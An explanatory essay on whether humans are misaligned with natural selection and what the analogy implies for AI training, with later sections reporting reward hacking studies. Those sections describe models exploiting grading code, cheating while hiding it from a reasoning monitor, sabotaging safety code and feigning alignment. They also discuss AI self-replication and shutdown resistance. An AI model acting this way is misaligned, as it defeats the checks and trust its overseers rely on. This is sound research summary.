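Kaj Sotala argues in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* that people could always limit their families, if only by killing or neglecting newborns. Among the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, parents disposed of about a fifth of their children. During one period of fieldwork among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. The Tapirapé of central Brazil allowed only three children per family. Sotala thinks the usual story about contraception, in which the desire for sex was enough to produce children until contraception arrived, misrepresents the past as well as the present.

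A newborn dies if nobody takes care of it, so sexual desire alone was never enough for people to leave descendants. They also had to want children and want to look after them. Sotala thinks evolution gave us these desires along with many others, and that our circumstances influence how much weight we give each one. Foragers have to carry their children around and feed them into their teens, so they want fewer than farmers, who can put children to work. On this view, a modern couple who stop at one child because housing is expensive are weighing much the same desires as their ancestors did.

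The evidence for his contrast between foragers and farmers is mixed. Bentley, Jasienska and Goldberg (1993) describe a large comparison of subsistence societies by Campbell and Wood that found no significant difference in average fertility between foragers, people who cultivate gardens and farmers. Page, Ringen and colleagues (2024), in *Women’s subsistence strategies predict fertility across cultures, but context matters*, did find a connection, though the title suggests it depends on context. However, fertility rates count only births, so they can't settle the matter. If foragers and farmers had equally many babies but foragers killed more of them, forager families would still be smaller.

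His broader claim doesn't depend on that contrast, because many people clearly still want children now that contraception is available. Sotala cites a 2022 poll in which 22 per cent of people neither had children nor wanted any, and he takes the other 78 per cent to have children or want them. Some of these may have had children without wanting to, but a majority probably do want them or are glad to have them. If our ancestors had reproduced only because of sexual desire, reliable contraception should have had a much more drastic effect.

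A critic replied under Sotala's post that none of this contradicts the claim that humans are misaligned with evolution. The critic took that claim to mean that people's old desires now have different consequences, not that people suddenly acquired a new desire to make art or to avoid having children. The old desires used to lead people to have enough children to replace themselves, and in many countries they no longer do. Sotala agreed with this version of the claim but rejects a stronger one, in which human behaviour has become completely detached from what evolution favoured.

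Whether humans are a good example of selection-misalignment depends on the choice of X from the last section. If we say that selection was for caring about one's children, humans are a poor example, because most parents still care about their children a great deal. If we say that it was for leaving more descendants than others do, humans are a good example, because few people pursue this. The Swedish study suggests that those who choose small families end up with fewer descendants.

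The loss so far is partial. A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* says that humans produce babies at a rate far better than chance but far below the optimum. The post's author suggests that we may be closer to the optimum than this implies. A stronger urge to reproduce might have left people less time for other things, such as building industrial societies, and there might then be fewer humans in 2026. This is possible, but the commenter asks how anybody could measure it. The argument also concerns the size of the whole population, and a man who declines to donate sperm today isn't helping his own genes by keeping industry going.

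### Selection goes on

Whatever people want, those who have more children than others still contribute more to the next generation. Small families don't stop selection, because selection depends on differences in family size, not on the average.

Goodman and colleagues review several studies that found selection in living populations. One of the most consistent findings, in traditional and modern societies, is that selection favours men and women who have their first child early. One study with unusually detailed medical data found that selection among American women favoured shorter height, lower cholesterol and lower blood pressure. These studies measured fitness by counting children, which would be misleading if large families led to fewer grandchildren. The Swedish results suggest that counting children is a reasonable measure in a modern population.

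Several commenters on Cannell's post expect selection to close the gap. People who don't want children leave few descendants, so the share of people who do want them should grow over the generations. This is plausible if the desire for children is heritable, but it could take a long time. Suppose that 1 per cent of a population strongly wants children and has an average of 2.2 surviving children, that the others have an average of 1.8, and that children always take after their parents. The ratio of the first type to the second then grows by a factor of 2.2/1.8, or about 1.22, in each generation, so the first type needs about 23 generations to become half the population. At 30 years per generation, that is almost 700 years. It would take longer if children only partly resembled their parents.

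Economic and cultural changes can alter family size much faster. Kaplan and colleagues note that fertility fell markedly in most of Asia, Latin America and the Middle East between 1965 and 1985, less than a generation. An inherited trait that is associated with large families today may no longer be by the time its carriers' grandchildren decide how many children to have.

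## Evolution as an analogy for training AI

People who say that humans are misaligned with evolution, and give condoms as an example, are usually worried about AI rather than birth rates. They fear that training could produce a very capable AI system that pursues something its developers never wanted. The misalignment argument concludes that the human case shows nothing about AI, because nothing can be misaligned with selection. Whether that is right depends on what people take the human case to show, and they have used it to support more claims over the years.

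### From an illustration to a warning

Programmers write an objective function, and a training process adjusts a neural network's parameters until its outputs score well. The trained network need not pursue any objective itself. One that sorts photographs, for example, just turns each picture into a label. But *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) pointed out that training might also produce a network that compares plans and picks the one that does best by an objective of its own. The paper called such a network a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below". Its objective would be whatever happened to give good results in training, not something a person had chosen.

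Their simplest example is a program that learns to find its way through mazes. It scores 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and all the doors in training happen to be red, so a program that looks for doors gets the same score as one that looks for red things. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the first program still finds a door, while the second navigates just as skilfully to a red object.

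Hubinger and colleagues then offered evolution as an example from another field. Most organisms, such as plants, follow rules that selection has favoured. Humans also make plans for goals of their own, so they can do things that are new in the history of life, such as building computers or deciding not to have children. They call this "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and leave the careful arguments to later sections.

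In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares uses the analogy to support his prediction of a "sharp left turn". He imagines a company that trains AI systems in video games and simulations. The systems pursue the goals that the operators describe in English, let certain characters shut them down, and answer moral questions correctly. Then one of them becomes able to master fields far outside its training, much as humans reached the moon although selection had never favoured skill at building rockets. Soares expects its skills, but not its good behaviour, to carry over to the new situation. His "central analogy" is that selection gave our ancestors drives such as hunger that helped them pass on their genes, but humans went on to invent condoms.

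He also gives a reason that doesn't depend on the example of apes. An AI can learn the same lessons about accurate thinking from many different tasks, because accurate thinking is useful for nearly everything. No comparable pressure pushes an AI's goals towards its developers' goals. An AI with almost any goal also has a reason to avoid being shut down, which works against any training to accept shutdown.

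Eliezer Yudkowsky used the human case as evidence in the same year in *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect disaster, which appears on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's site. He argues that developers can't train a dangerous AI by letting it kill its operators and then penalising it. They have to train systems in safe conditions and hope that good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones, where the first serious failure may leave no chance to try again. According to Yudkowsky, even very hard training on an exact criterion doesn't produce an AI that keeps pursuing that criterion in new conditions. He says this is what happened in the only case we know about, human evolution. TurnTrout, the pen name of an alignment researcher, includes this passage in a list of quotations he disagrees with.

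"You Don't Get What You Train For", a chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), is devoted to the comparison. One reply to the book, *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, calls the comparison their primary argument that alignment methods based on gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, are doomed. Yudkowsky and Soares do acknowledge differences. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the book's online supplement, suggests that the comparison with natural selection might explain why the language models of 2024 still seemed shallower than people. It also warns against assuming an AI is friendly because it sounds friendly, since it could predict what friendly people say without being friendly, just as a sober person can predict what drunk people will say.

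### The analogy without a goal

These writers often speak of "evolution's objective" or its "loss function", and the forum commenter is right to object to that. But the objection affects only the wording. The same reasoning can do without a goal for evolution:

1. Selection strongly favoured whatever made our ancestors' genes more common.
2. It produced humans, who make plans and mostly pursue other things.
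3. Training also keeps the changes that do well by some criterion.
4. So a trained system may pursue something other than what its training favoured.

This is selection-misalignment, which requires only a selection criterion. It is difficult to apply because people can describe what selection favoured in several ways, and humans look much better aligned under some descriptions than others.

Another worry is that humans are an odd choice of example. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* discusses the fact that evolution also made bacteria and trees, which make up more of life on Earth than humans do. Very few evolved species pursue anything in the sense that matters here, and hardly any use contraception. This would be a strong objection if the claim were about what selection usually produces, but the claim is about planners that can act in ways their ancestors never did,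 and humans are nearly the only example of those.

One example can show that something is possible, but it is very little evidence of how often it happens. The last step of the misalignment argument is therefore false as stated. If AI training resembles selection in the relevant way, the human case does show that strong and lengthy selection for X can leave an agent pursuing Y. The maze with red doors shows the same thing without any biology, but neither example is enough to establish that this will happen rather than that it may.

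### Gradient descent and selection

Gradient descent works by calculating which way to change each parameter. Suppose a network has one parameter w, and its loss, a score for how badly it does, is (w − 3)². At w = 1 the loss is 4, and its slope there is −4, so the loss falls as w rises. The computer moves w against the slope by a small multiple of it, say 0.1 times. This takes w to 1.4 and the loss to 2.56. The next step takes w to 1.72 and the loss to about 1.64, and so on towards 3. A large language model has billions of parameters, and its loss mostly measures how badly it predicts the next word of a text, but each step has the same form:

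new parameters = old parameters − α × gradient

The gradient is the list of slopes for all the parameters, and α, the learning rate, determines the size of the step.

Selection calculates no slopes. Yet Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2021), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, prove that a simple kind of selection follows the same path on average. They change all the parameters of a network at random and keep the new version only if its loss is no higher. With a single parameter and small changes, about half of the changes go downhill and survive. If the changes are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average movement per attempt is

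σ ÷ √(2π), or about 0.4σ, downhill

In another version, harmful changes sometimes survive, much as drift sometimes preserves harmful mutations. A change that raises the loss by ΔU survives with probability e^(−βΔU), where a larger β means stricter selection. The average movement per attempt is then −(βσ²/2) × gradient, which is exactly gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2.

Whitelam and colleagues tested the strict version on a network with 90 parameters that had to reproduce a sine wave. Individual runs wandered around the path of gradient descent, but the average of 1,000 runs stayed close to it. The wandering is inefficient because each attempt still moves the network only 0.4σ downhill on average, while the random movement in all the other directions is typically about 6.7σ. With a million parameters, the random movement would be about 700σ. These random movements tend to cancel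 out over many attempts, but gradient descent doesn't make them at all.

The proof covers a single network that faces a fixed loss and changes by vanishingly small mutations. A similar result holds for a simple model of reproduction, in which a parent splits in two and the fitter offspring is more likely to become the next parent. This model requires a fixed rule that gives every genome a score, a genome made up of continuous quantities, and mutations that are tiny and equally likely in every direction. Mutations must also be rare enough that each has spread or disappeared before the next one arises. No organism meets all these conditions, since fitness in the wild often depends on the rest of the population, DNA comes in discrete letters, and sexual reproduction mixes genes.

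Even where the correspondence holds, we can conclude little from it. A process that only tries out tiny changes gets no information about its surroundings except which way is downhill, so unsurprisingly it goes downhill. The randomness also differs. In ordinary training it comes from using a small random batch of examples at each step, so two parameters that respond to the same examples tend to move together, whereas random mutations move them independently. Most importantly, the proof is about the direction of small steps. We can't use it to determine whether the finished network looks for doors or for red things, because both behaviors have the same loss in training.

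Several differences affect the third premise more directly. The criterion in a training run usually stays fixed, while natural selection may favour a toxin at one time and oppose it at another. Sotala thinks this makes AI systems more likely than organisms to do what they were selected for. When the program AlphaGo learned to play the board game Go, its opponents' tactics changed, but a win always meant controlling more territory. Gradient descent also adjusts all of a network's parameters to lower the whole network's loss, so it has no close counterpart to the mouse gene that spreads by killing the sperm that lack it.

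Training also provides much richer feedback than natural selection. Selection depends on little more than how many descendants an organism leaves, while a language model gets a score for every word it tries to predict. Developers can stop, look at what the system does, change the data or the scoring, and start again. Soares accepts that people who can foresee a problem and adjust the training have a better chance than natural selection had.

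A further comparison concerns the role of reward. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and receives a number, the reward, for how well they worked. In one of the simplest methods,

change in parameters = α × reward × (the direction that makes the action more likely)

Doubling the reward doubles the size of the change, but the direction of the change depends on what the system did. Some researchers conclude that reward measures how strongly training reinforces a behaviour, rather than being a target that the system learns to aim at, much as Sotala says of fitness. They mention an experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), in which a simulated mouse learned to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the experimenters moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. Its goal was wrong by the standard of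 the reward, although going to the corner was consistent with what it had done throughout training.

That is a sensible way to study simple systems, but it is easier to apply in hindsight. During training, going to the corner and going to the cheese required the same movements, so nobody could have told from those movements which of the two the mouse had learned. The method also helps less with a system that can plan, because such a system can pursue an old goal by means it never used in training.

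### What corresponds to what

Hubinger and colleagues treat evolution as the counterpart of a training run and the human brain as the counterpart of the trained network. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, agrees and extends the comparison. He thinks the word "learning" should refer to what a language model picks up from the examples in its prompt, after gradient descent has finished. He adds that, under a few assumptions, evolution also follows the gradient of fitness, though much less efficiently.

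Other researchers think evolution corresponds to a different part of AI development. In the LessWrong post *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, CuriousApe11 (2023) asked how the two processes compare, and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes answered that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm. The human genome has about three billion letters and the brain has about a hundred trillion connections, so the genome can't list each connection. It has to specify a brain that learns and a system of pleasures and pains that guides the learning. On this view, a human childhood corresponds to a training run, and evolution corresponds to the whole field of AI research, in which researchers try different designs and keep those that work.

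Byrnes notes that some psychologists, including Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, think learning during a lifetime plays a smaller role. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to this view. If the psychologists are right, the genome determines more of what people want, and a training run looks more like evolution again.

The choice affects what the human case is evidence for. If evolution corresponds to a training run, contraception suggests that a trained network may depart from its training criterion. If evolution corresponds to the research field, the human case involves two gaps. One is between people's desires and what their brains reward, as when a person refuses an addictive drug that would be intensely rewarding. The other is between people's desires and what spread their ancestors' genes, which corresponds to the gap between what an AI wants and what its designers hoped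 it would want. Designers can narrow that gap in ways that evolution can't, because they choose the training data and the rewards directly.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes dropping the analogy to wild evolution altogether, on the grounds that training a model for a particular task is more like breeding. Breeding does resemble training more closely in one important respect, because a breeder wants something, chooses which animals reproduce, and can change the choice after seeing the offspring. The results of breeding are also more mixed than the story about condoms. Most dogs get on with humans, as they were bred to, but many bulldogs have trouble breathing because people bred them for short faces. The analogy still leaves out a danger that Yudkowsky and Soares care about, since no breeder has had to deal with an animal that understood what the breeder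 was looking for.

### Pope's objections

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) is the most detailed attack on the analogy, and won first prize in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. It starts with the sudden rise in human abilities. An animal learns throughout its life, but almost everything it has learned is lost when it dies, and only its genes reach the next generation. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years, during which selection adjusts the genes once. Humans then began to pass on some of what they learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would have accumulated knowledge about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. Pope thinks this explains the sudden rise without any sudden improvement in the brain.

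AI developers have no such reserve to release. They put most of their computing power into one large model, which keeps what it learns, rather than training millions of separate learners, deleting them all, and then making one small change to the design. Pope says that to repeat evolution's failure, they would have to build a learner whose rewards had nothing to do with human values, give it about a billion times as much optimisation as the process that designed it, and let it run without supervision. He compares evolution to a car company run by insane space clowns. Its cars explode because the clowns use landmines as hubcaps, so other carmakers have nothing to learn from the explosions.

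He also denies that modern humans are a trained system in new surroundings. Brains keep learning throughout life, so people today and their distant ancestors are the products of different training runs. A system trained on one kind of data and a fresh copy trained on another should be expected to behave differently.

Quintin Pope concludes that if we understand why humans advanced so quickly, and the same cause doesn't apply to AI, we should stop citing evolution as evidence about AI progress. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that this standard is far too strict, since it would rule out most arguments from past cases, and that sceptics don't apply it elsewhere. Pope also oversimplifies the biology, because some other animals pass on what they have learned. Young chimpanzees, for example, learn to crack nuts by watching their elders.

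Pope's point about separate training runs is good, but it doesn't cover everyone. Many women who grew up before the contraceptive pill came on the market in 1960 started taking it as adults. They were still learning, as he says all humans are, but this learning did not make having descendants their goal.

So Pope's essay weakens the claim about speed more than the claim about goals. If he is right about culture, the human past gives little reason to expect a sudden jump in AI abilities from ordinary training. He accepts that a jump could happen in other ways, such as AI systems doing much of the research on AI or gathering their own training data. But he thinks developers could study those processes in advance.

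Pope also lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in AI capabilities, and expects none of the advances to seriously undermine any of the techniques. He sees this as a reason to think that alignment will survive further progress. This would not persuade Soares, who expects techniques to keep working until a system becomes general enough to be dangerous. Soares admits that his theory has an "inconvenient property": most of the advance evidence for it is already available, so people who are sceptical now will probably remain so until it is too late. His position is consistent, but ordinary progress can't do much to test his prediction, so the quality of his reasons matters more.

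### Whether behaviour may diverge or will

Sotala and the critic who replied to his post about fitness applied the same distinction to AI. The weak form of the argument from evolution, which Sotala accepts, is that a system's behaviour may diverge from what its developers intended by some unknown amount once conditions change. The strong form, which he rejects but thinks many writers imply, is that human evolution shows an AI will diverge catastrophically by default.

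The critic thought the weak form was worrying enough. Some drives, such as the urge to blink, are tied closely to one behaviour. Others, such as curiosity or the fear of death, can be acted on in many ways, and a planner can find new ones. Until recently nobody could do anything to eradicate a disease. Then, within a few generations, people eradicated smallpox, using unprecedented laboratories and international organisations. They needed no new drive to do it, so old drives can lead to radically new behaviour when a planner gets new options.

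Sotala replied that ancient people would have understood why anyone would want to get rid of a disease. A warrior from a distant tribe might despise office work, but we can still understand the motives of Homer's characters. He thinks that if an AI's values carried over to new conditions that well, people would generally be happy with the result.

This is the best reply to the strong form, but it judges the outcome from the human point of view. People approve of how human drives have carried over because they have those drives. In the analogy, humans correspond to the AI, and natural selection corresponds to the humans training it. Measured by descendants, the outcome is less reassuring, because the same lasting drives have led many people to have much smaller families than they could. The human case therefore supports both the strong form and the reply.

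The analogy can't be used to estimate how bad the divergence would be. That depends on the drives, the new options and the standard one applies, none of which carries over from apes to neural networks. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* considers the book's argument with these factors in mind. It is part of a series about getting useful work from powerful AI systems by controlling both their motivations and their options. If the options are limited enough, a system with somewhat strange goals need not be a disaster. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* presents the view, opposite to Soares's, that alignment might carry over further than capabilities do. It attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much AI systems will act on their own and how closely people will supervise them. Its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

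Some defenders of the analogy never meant it as evidence in this sense. They use it to draw attention to features of training that could give an AI unwanted goals. Once someone has noticed that an AI that seeks red things and one that seeks doors score the same in training, they say, that person can think about training directly, without reference to evolution. Critics answer that comparing processes with different mechanisms can also draw attention to the wrong features. One critic asked what else the analogy had ever predicted, and why anyone should trust it to predict doom when it doesn't help with, for example, choosing between two versions of gradient descent.

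That question is fair to ask of anyone who relies on the analogy for a forecast. If someone only got an idea from the analogy, it is reasonable to ask instead whether trained systems behave as the idea suggests.

### Models that exploit their graders

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported how OpenAI's model o3 performed on a set of AI research tasks. In 39 of 128 attempts, about 30 per cent, o3 tried to get a high score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task. In one task it was supposed to make some code run faster, but it searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring program had already worked out, and submitted that. On another set of tasks it exploited the scoring in only 8 of 1,087 attempts. METR suspected that the rate was lower because o3 couldn't see the scoring code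 there. When METR asked o3 afterwards whether such behaviour matched the user's intentions, it answered no all ten times.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes the same sort of thing developing during training. A model had to write programs that passed a set of tests. It learned to end programs early in a way that the grader counted as success, so that the tests never ran. The model wrote out its reasoning before acting. A second model detected 95 per cent of such cases when it was given this reasoning, compared with 60 per cent when it was given only the actions. The researchers then lowered the first model's score whenever the second model flagged its reasoning. With enough of this training, the first model still cheated but no longer mentioned it in its reasoning.

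Such cheating is nearly the opposite of contraception, to which people sometimes compare it. A couple who use contraception get what they want but leave fewer descendants, so they do worse by the criterion that shaped their desires. A model that skips the tests does extremely well by its training criterion, but the developer doesn't get the working programs they wanted. The problem is the gap between the designer's aim and the selection criterion. Evolution in the wild can't illustrate this gap because it has no designer. For example, a cuckoo that leaves its eggs in another bird's nest hasn't cheated natural selection, since nobody wanted it to raise its own young.

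Ofria's experiment with digital organisms is the better precedent. He deleted every mutant that replicated too fast in a test, and ended up with organisms that replicated slowly only in the test. Baker and colleagues likewise penalised a sign of the behaviour they wanted to prevent, and got a model that no longer showed the sign. Developers' ability to inspect and revise is an advantage over natural selection, but each revision creates a new criterion, which may also differ from what they intend.

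*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) examined what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. The researchers gave a language model documents that described ways of exploiting graders, then trained it on real programming tasks whose graders had such weaknesses. The model learned to exploit them and, at about the same time, began to behave badly in tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. When the researchers asked it to help with code for an AI safety project, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, half of its answers involved reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims.

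The graders had rewarded cheating but never sabotage, so the experiment also shows the other gap, between the selection criterion and what the product does, which is the gap in the human case. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers supplied the documents about cheating and chose tasks with weak graders.

They also reduced the effect in some runs by telling the model during training that exploiting the grader was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in more than 99 per cent of cases, but the other bad behaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The graders rewarded the same behaviour with and without this instruction, so the selection criterion alone did not determine what the model learned.

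## When AI systems are themselves copied and selected

Developers copy a trained model onto many computers, base new versions on it and withdraw the versions that do badly. If the versions differ, pass on their differences and spread at different rates, selection acts on them as literally as it acts on RNA in a test tube. This argument doesn't depend on any likeness between evolution and training, so the objections in the last section don't apply to it.

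### Why Hendrycks expects selfish AI

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI systems will meet all three of Lewontin's conditions. They will vary, because armies, companies and private users will adapt them to different needs. Later systems will resemble earlier ones, because developers customise existing systems, and even those who train a new one from scratch reuse designs and data that worked before. Some systems will spread further than others, because more people will buy, copy or imitate them.

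Hendrycks argues that being useful helps a system spread, but so does merely appearing useful. A system that a company has built into its daily operations is also more likely to survive than one that is easy to switch off. A system told never to break the law has fewer options than one told only not to get caught breaking it, so he expects it to do less well for its owner. Companies that insist on the stricter kind will then fall behind those that don't, so he thinks a few careful developers can't solve the problem. He also expects change to be fast, because a generation of AI systems might last minutes, while a human generation takes decades.

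Hendrycks sums up the undesirable traits as selfishness, by which he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others. Such behaviour requires no bad intentions. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mother ready to mate again sooner, and they can do this without knowing anything about genes. On this definition, even a program that takes over somebody's job is often behaving selfishly. Taking over a job is very different from resisting human control, so evidence that successful AI systems are selfish in this broad sense wouldn't show that they are dangerous. Hendrycks also accepts, in an appendix, that seeking power and preserving oneself can sometimes reduce fitness.

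His best evidence that competition is already pushing AI in a bad direction is the history of the field. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. Later systems learned for themselves and performed much better, but even their developers don't fully understand how they work. Nobody wanted the newer systems to be hard to understand, but that came with selecting *for* performance, so Sober would call it selection *of* obscurity.

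### Same conditions, opposite results

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions, but they object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He needs only those conditions to show that selection will happen, but his reason for expecting selfishness comes mostly from wild animals, whose reproduction nobody controls.

Dogs meet the same conditions. Breeders generally kill dogs that attack people, or at least don't breed from them, and most breeds are friendly as a result. Other breeders selected dogs for fighting and produced aggressive breeds. Wolves, spaniels and pit bulls all meet the conditions, so we can't use them to predict which sort of animal to expect.

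Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, Boudry and Friederich say, today's AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop and release. GPT-5, for example, did not evolve from GPT-4 through competition with other language models in the wild. They add that domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since an army could select its AI systems for being deadly.

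Hendrycks anticipated part of this reply. He thinks the distinction between artificial and natural selection matters little here, because developers have to choose whatever is competitive to stay in business. On this view, "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection", and people merely carry it out.

Boudry and Friederich answer that competition can also make products safer. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety and partly because of regulation. Pan Am went bankrupt after the 1988 bombing of one of its planes over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to its collapse. In a popular account of their paper, Boudry similarly argues that governments may want killer robots, but not ones that would turn on their makers.

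The airline example shows that Hendrycks's conclusion doesn't follow from competition alone. But customers can only avoid faults they know about. They hear about plane crashes, while someone using an AI system may be satisfied with a convincing wrong answer. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI is harder to understand than an aeroplane, but point out that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. Those breeders sometimes got unexpected bad results, such as poisonous potatoes, but they could discover the fault by eating the potatoes.

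A harder case is a system that understands what its developers are selecting for and hides the traits they would reject. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system would already have to be selfish, so its deception can't explain how selection made it selfish. That would be a good reply if hiding a trait required a motive, but Ofria's digital organisms passed his test without having any. They were domesticated, since he controlled which of them survived, yet they evolved the trait he was trying to prevent. He did eventually fix the problem, which counts in Boudry and Friederich's favour, but the case shows that someone can control reproduction without controlling what they select for.

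### Darwinian spaces

Boudry and Friederich describe such differences with a framework from Peter Godfrey-Smith's book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). Godfrey-Smith thinks populations can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. He treats each respect as a dimension of a "Darwinian space" and places populations within it.

One dimension is the accuracy of copying. Another is the smoothness of the fitness landscape, meaning how gradually success changes as traits change. Slightly longer legs make a slight difference to a wolf's hunting, so its landscape is fairly smooth in that respect. The landscape for ordinary computer code is rugged, because changing one instruction can stop a program from working. A third is how much success depends on an individual's own characteristics. It depends on them very little if lightning determines which twin has children.

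The clearest cases of Darwinian evolution have plenty of variation, accurate but imperfect copying and a fairly smooth fitness landscape, so a population can improve by many small steps. Empires are a marginal case because some grow at the expense of others, but they don't have offspring in any clear sense. Most computer viruses are also marginal, since some spread better than others but they don't mutate.

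Boudry and Friederich give most weight to how much intelligent agents direct the process. Engineers can predict some effects of a change, so they can make large changes instead of small random ones. AI companies also borrow ideas from each other, so a new model may inherit features from many sources, not just its predecessor. Both facts make AI development less like the clearest Darwinian cases, but AI systems can spread in several ways, which differ in how Darwinian they are.

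| | Versions that developers choose | Models that customers choose | Programs that copy themselves without permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Exact, followed by deliberate changes | Exact, with features borrowed from rivals | Exact or nearly so |
| Fitness landscape | Fairly smooth for small changes to a network's parameters | Uneven, since customers overlook many changes | Rugged for ordinary code |
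| What success depends on | Results in the developer's tests | Quality, price, habit and what comes preinstalled | Spreading and avoiding deletion |
| Who sets the criterion | The developer | Many customers, none of whom decides the outcome | Nobody |

A developer who compares ten versions of a model and keeps the best selects much as a dog breeder does. The selection can be strong, because the developer discards nine of the ten versions at once. The traits it favors depend on the tests, which may not measure what the developer wants.

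When customers choose, the model's own qualities matter less. Hendrycks mentions that Microsoft helped Internet Explorer by preventing users from removing it and by requiring it for some websites, so the browser was widespread partly for reasons other than how well it worked. Many separate choices can also add up to a result that nobody chose. Suppose that two chatbots start with the same number of customers. One flatters people and loses 5 per cent of its customers each month, while the other is franker and loses 10 per cent. If neither gains new customers, the flattering one will have about 66 per cent of the remaining customers after a year, even if none of them wanted flattery to become more common.

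Programs that copy themselves without permission are furthest from human control. People try to delete them, so those that are hard to find or remove will tend to last, whatever their developers intended. The direction of selection is easiest to predict here, and it is roughly the one Hendrycks fears. Boudry and Friederich agree with him about this case, which they compare to domestic animals "going feral". They think superintelligent systems that reproduced and competed without human supervision could be a grave danger.

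They also suggest that such systems might plan their own successors, in which case selection would not be blind. This is a reason to doubt that the systems would come to resemble wild animals. It is less reassuring about safety, because the systems rather than people would choose what to select for.

### Can AI systems copy themselves?

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives results from 11 tests of skills needed for self-replication. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The models did best on simplified versions of the early stages of self-replication and struggled with the later ones.

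The institute judged that these models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, where a system would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. If a system had a 60 per cent chance at each of five independent steps, it would complete all five only about 8 per cent of the time. It could try again, but each failure would give somebody another chance to catch it. The institute also reported no evidence that models had tried to replicate spontaneously. Its tests measured what models can do when someone gives them the task, rather than what they tend to do.

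*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers later work and is similarly cautious. It treats results on self-replication and resistance to shutdown as early evidence about particular abilities, not as evidence that current systems could escape human control entirely. But it recommends continuously monitoring systems with advanced hacking skills, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, in case they could power agents that carry out cyberattacks on their own.

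An AI system that copied itself would not necessarily evolve. Simple replicators got the variation they needed from copying errors, but computers make too few errors when they copy files. A thousand copies of one model would therefore be like the identical wolves at the beginning, with no differences for selection to act on. Variation would have to come from another source, such as systems that retrained their copies or people who released many different models. Copies could do a great deal of harm without variation, but natural selection would not be the cause.

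### How strong the selection is

Hendrycks writes that because natural selection is certain under basic conditions, the only remaining question is how intense it will be. Its direction is also an open question, as the dogs show, but he is right that intensity matters. He says selection would be more intense with systems that adapt quickly, many different systems and fierce competition.

The changes developers make between versions also matter. Hendrycks's more precise statement of the conditions for natural selection follows Godfrey-Smith's recipe, which requires that offspring inherit the trait without bias. Developers try to create such a bias. If they find that a model deceives its users, they can retrain it before basing the next version on it. In the Price equation, the effect of this retraining belongs to the transmission term, which can cancel the effect of selection.

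Suppose models with some unwanted trait produce σ times as many successors as models without it, developers remove the trait from a fraction u of those successors, and it never reappears by itself. The earlier formula for copying errors, with 1 − u as the chance of a correct copy, then gives the long-run share of models with the trait. If the trait gives a 20 per cent advantage (σ = 1.2) and developers remove it from a tenth of the successors (u = 0.1), 40 per cent of models end up with it. If they remove it from more than a sixth, it disappears. If models with the trait produce ten times as many successors, developers have to remove it from more than 90 per cent of them to eliminate it.

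Nobody knows these numbers for any real trait, and they could change quickly. Developers can remove only what they detect, and Baker and colleagues' model learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning. The advantage depends on the market and the law. Hendrycks's proposals would affect both numbers. He wants more safety research, which could help developers find and remove dangerous traits, and he wants companies and countries to cooperate so that competition gives those traits less of an advantage.
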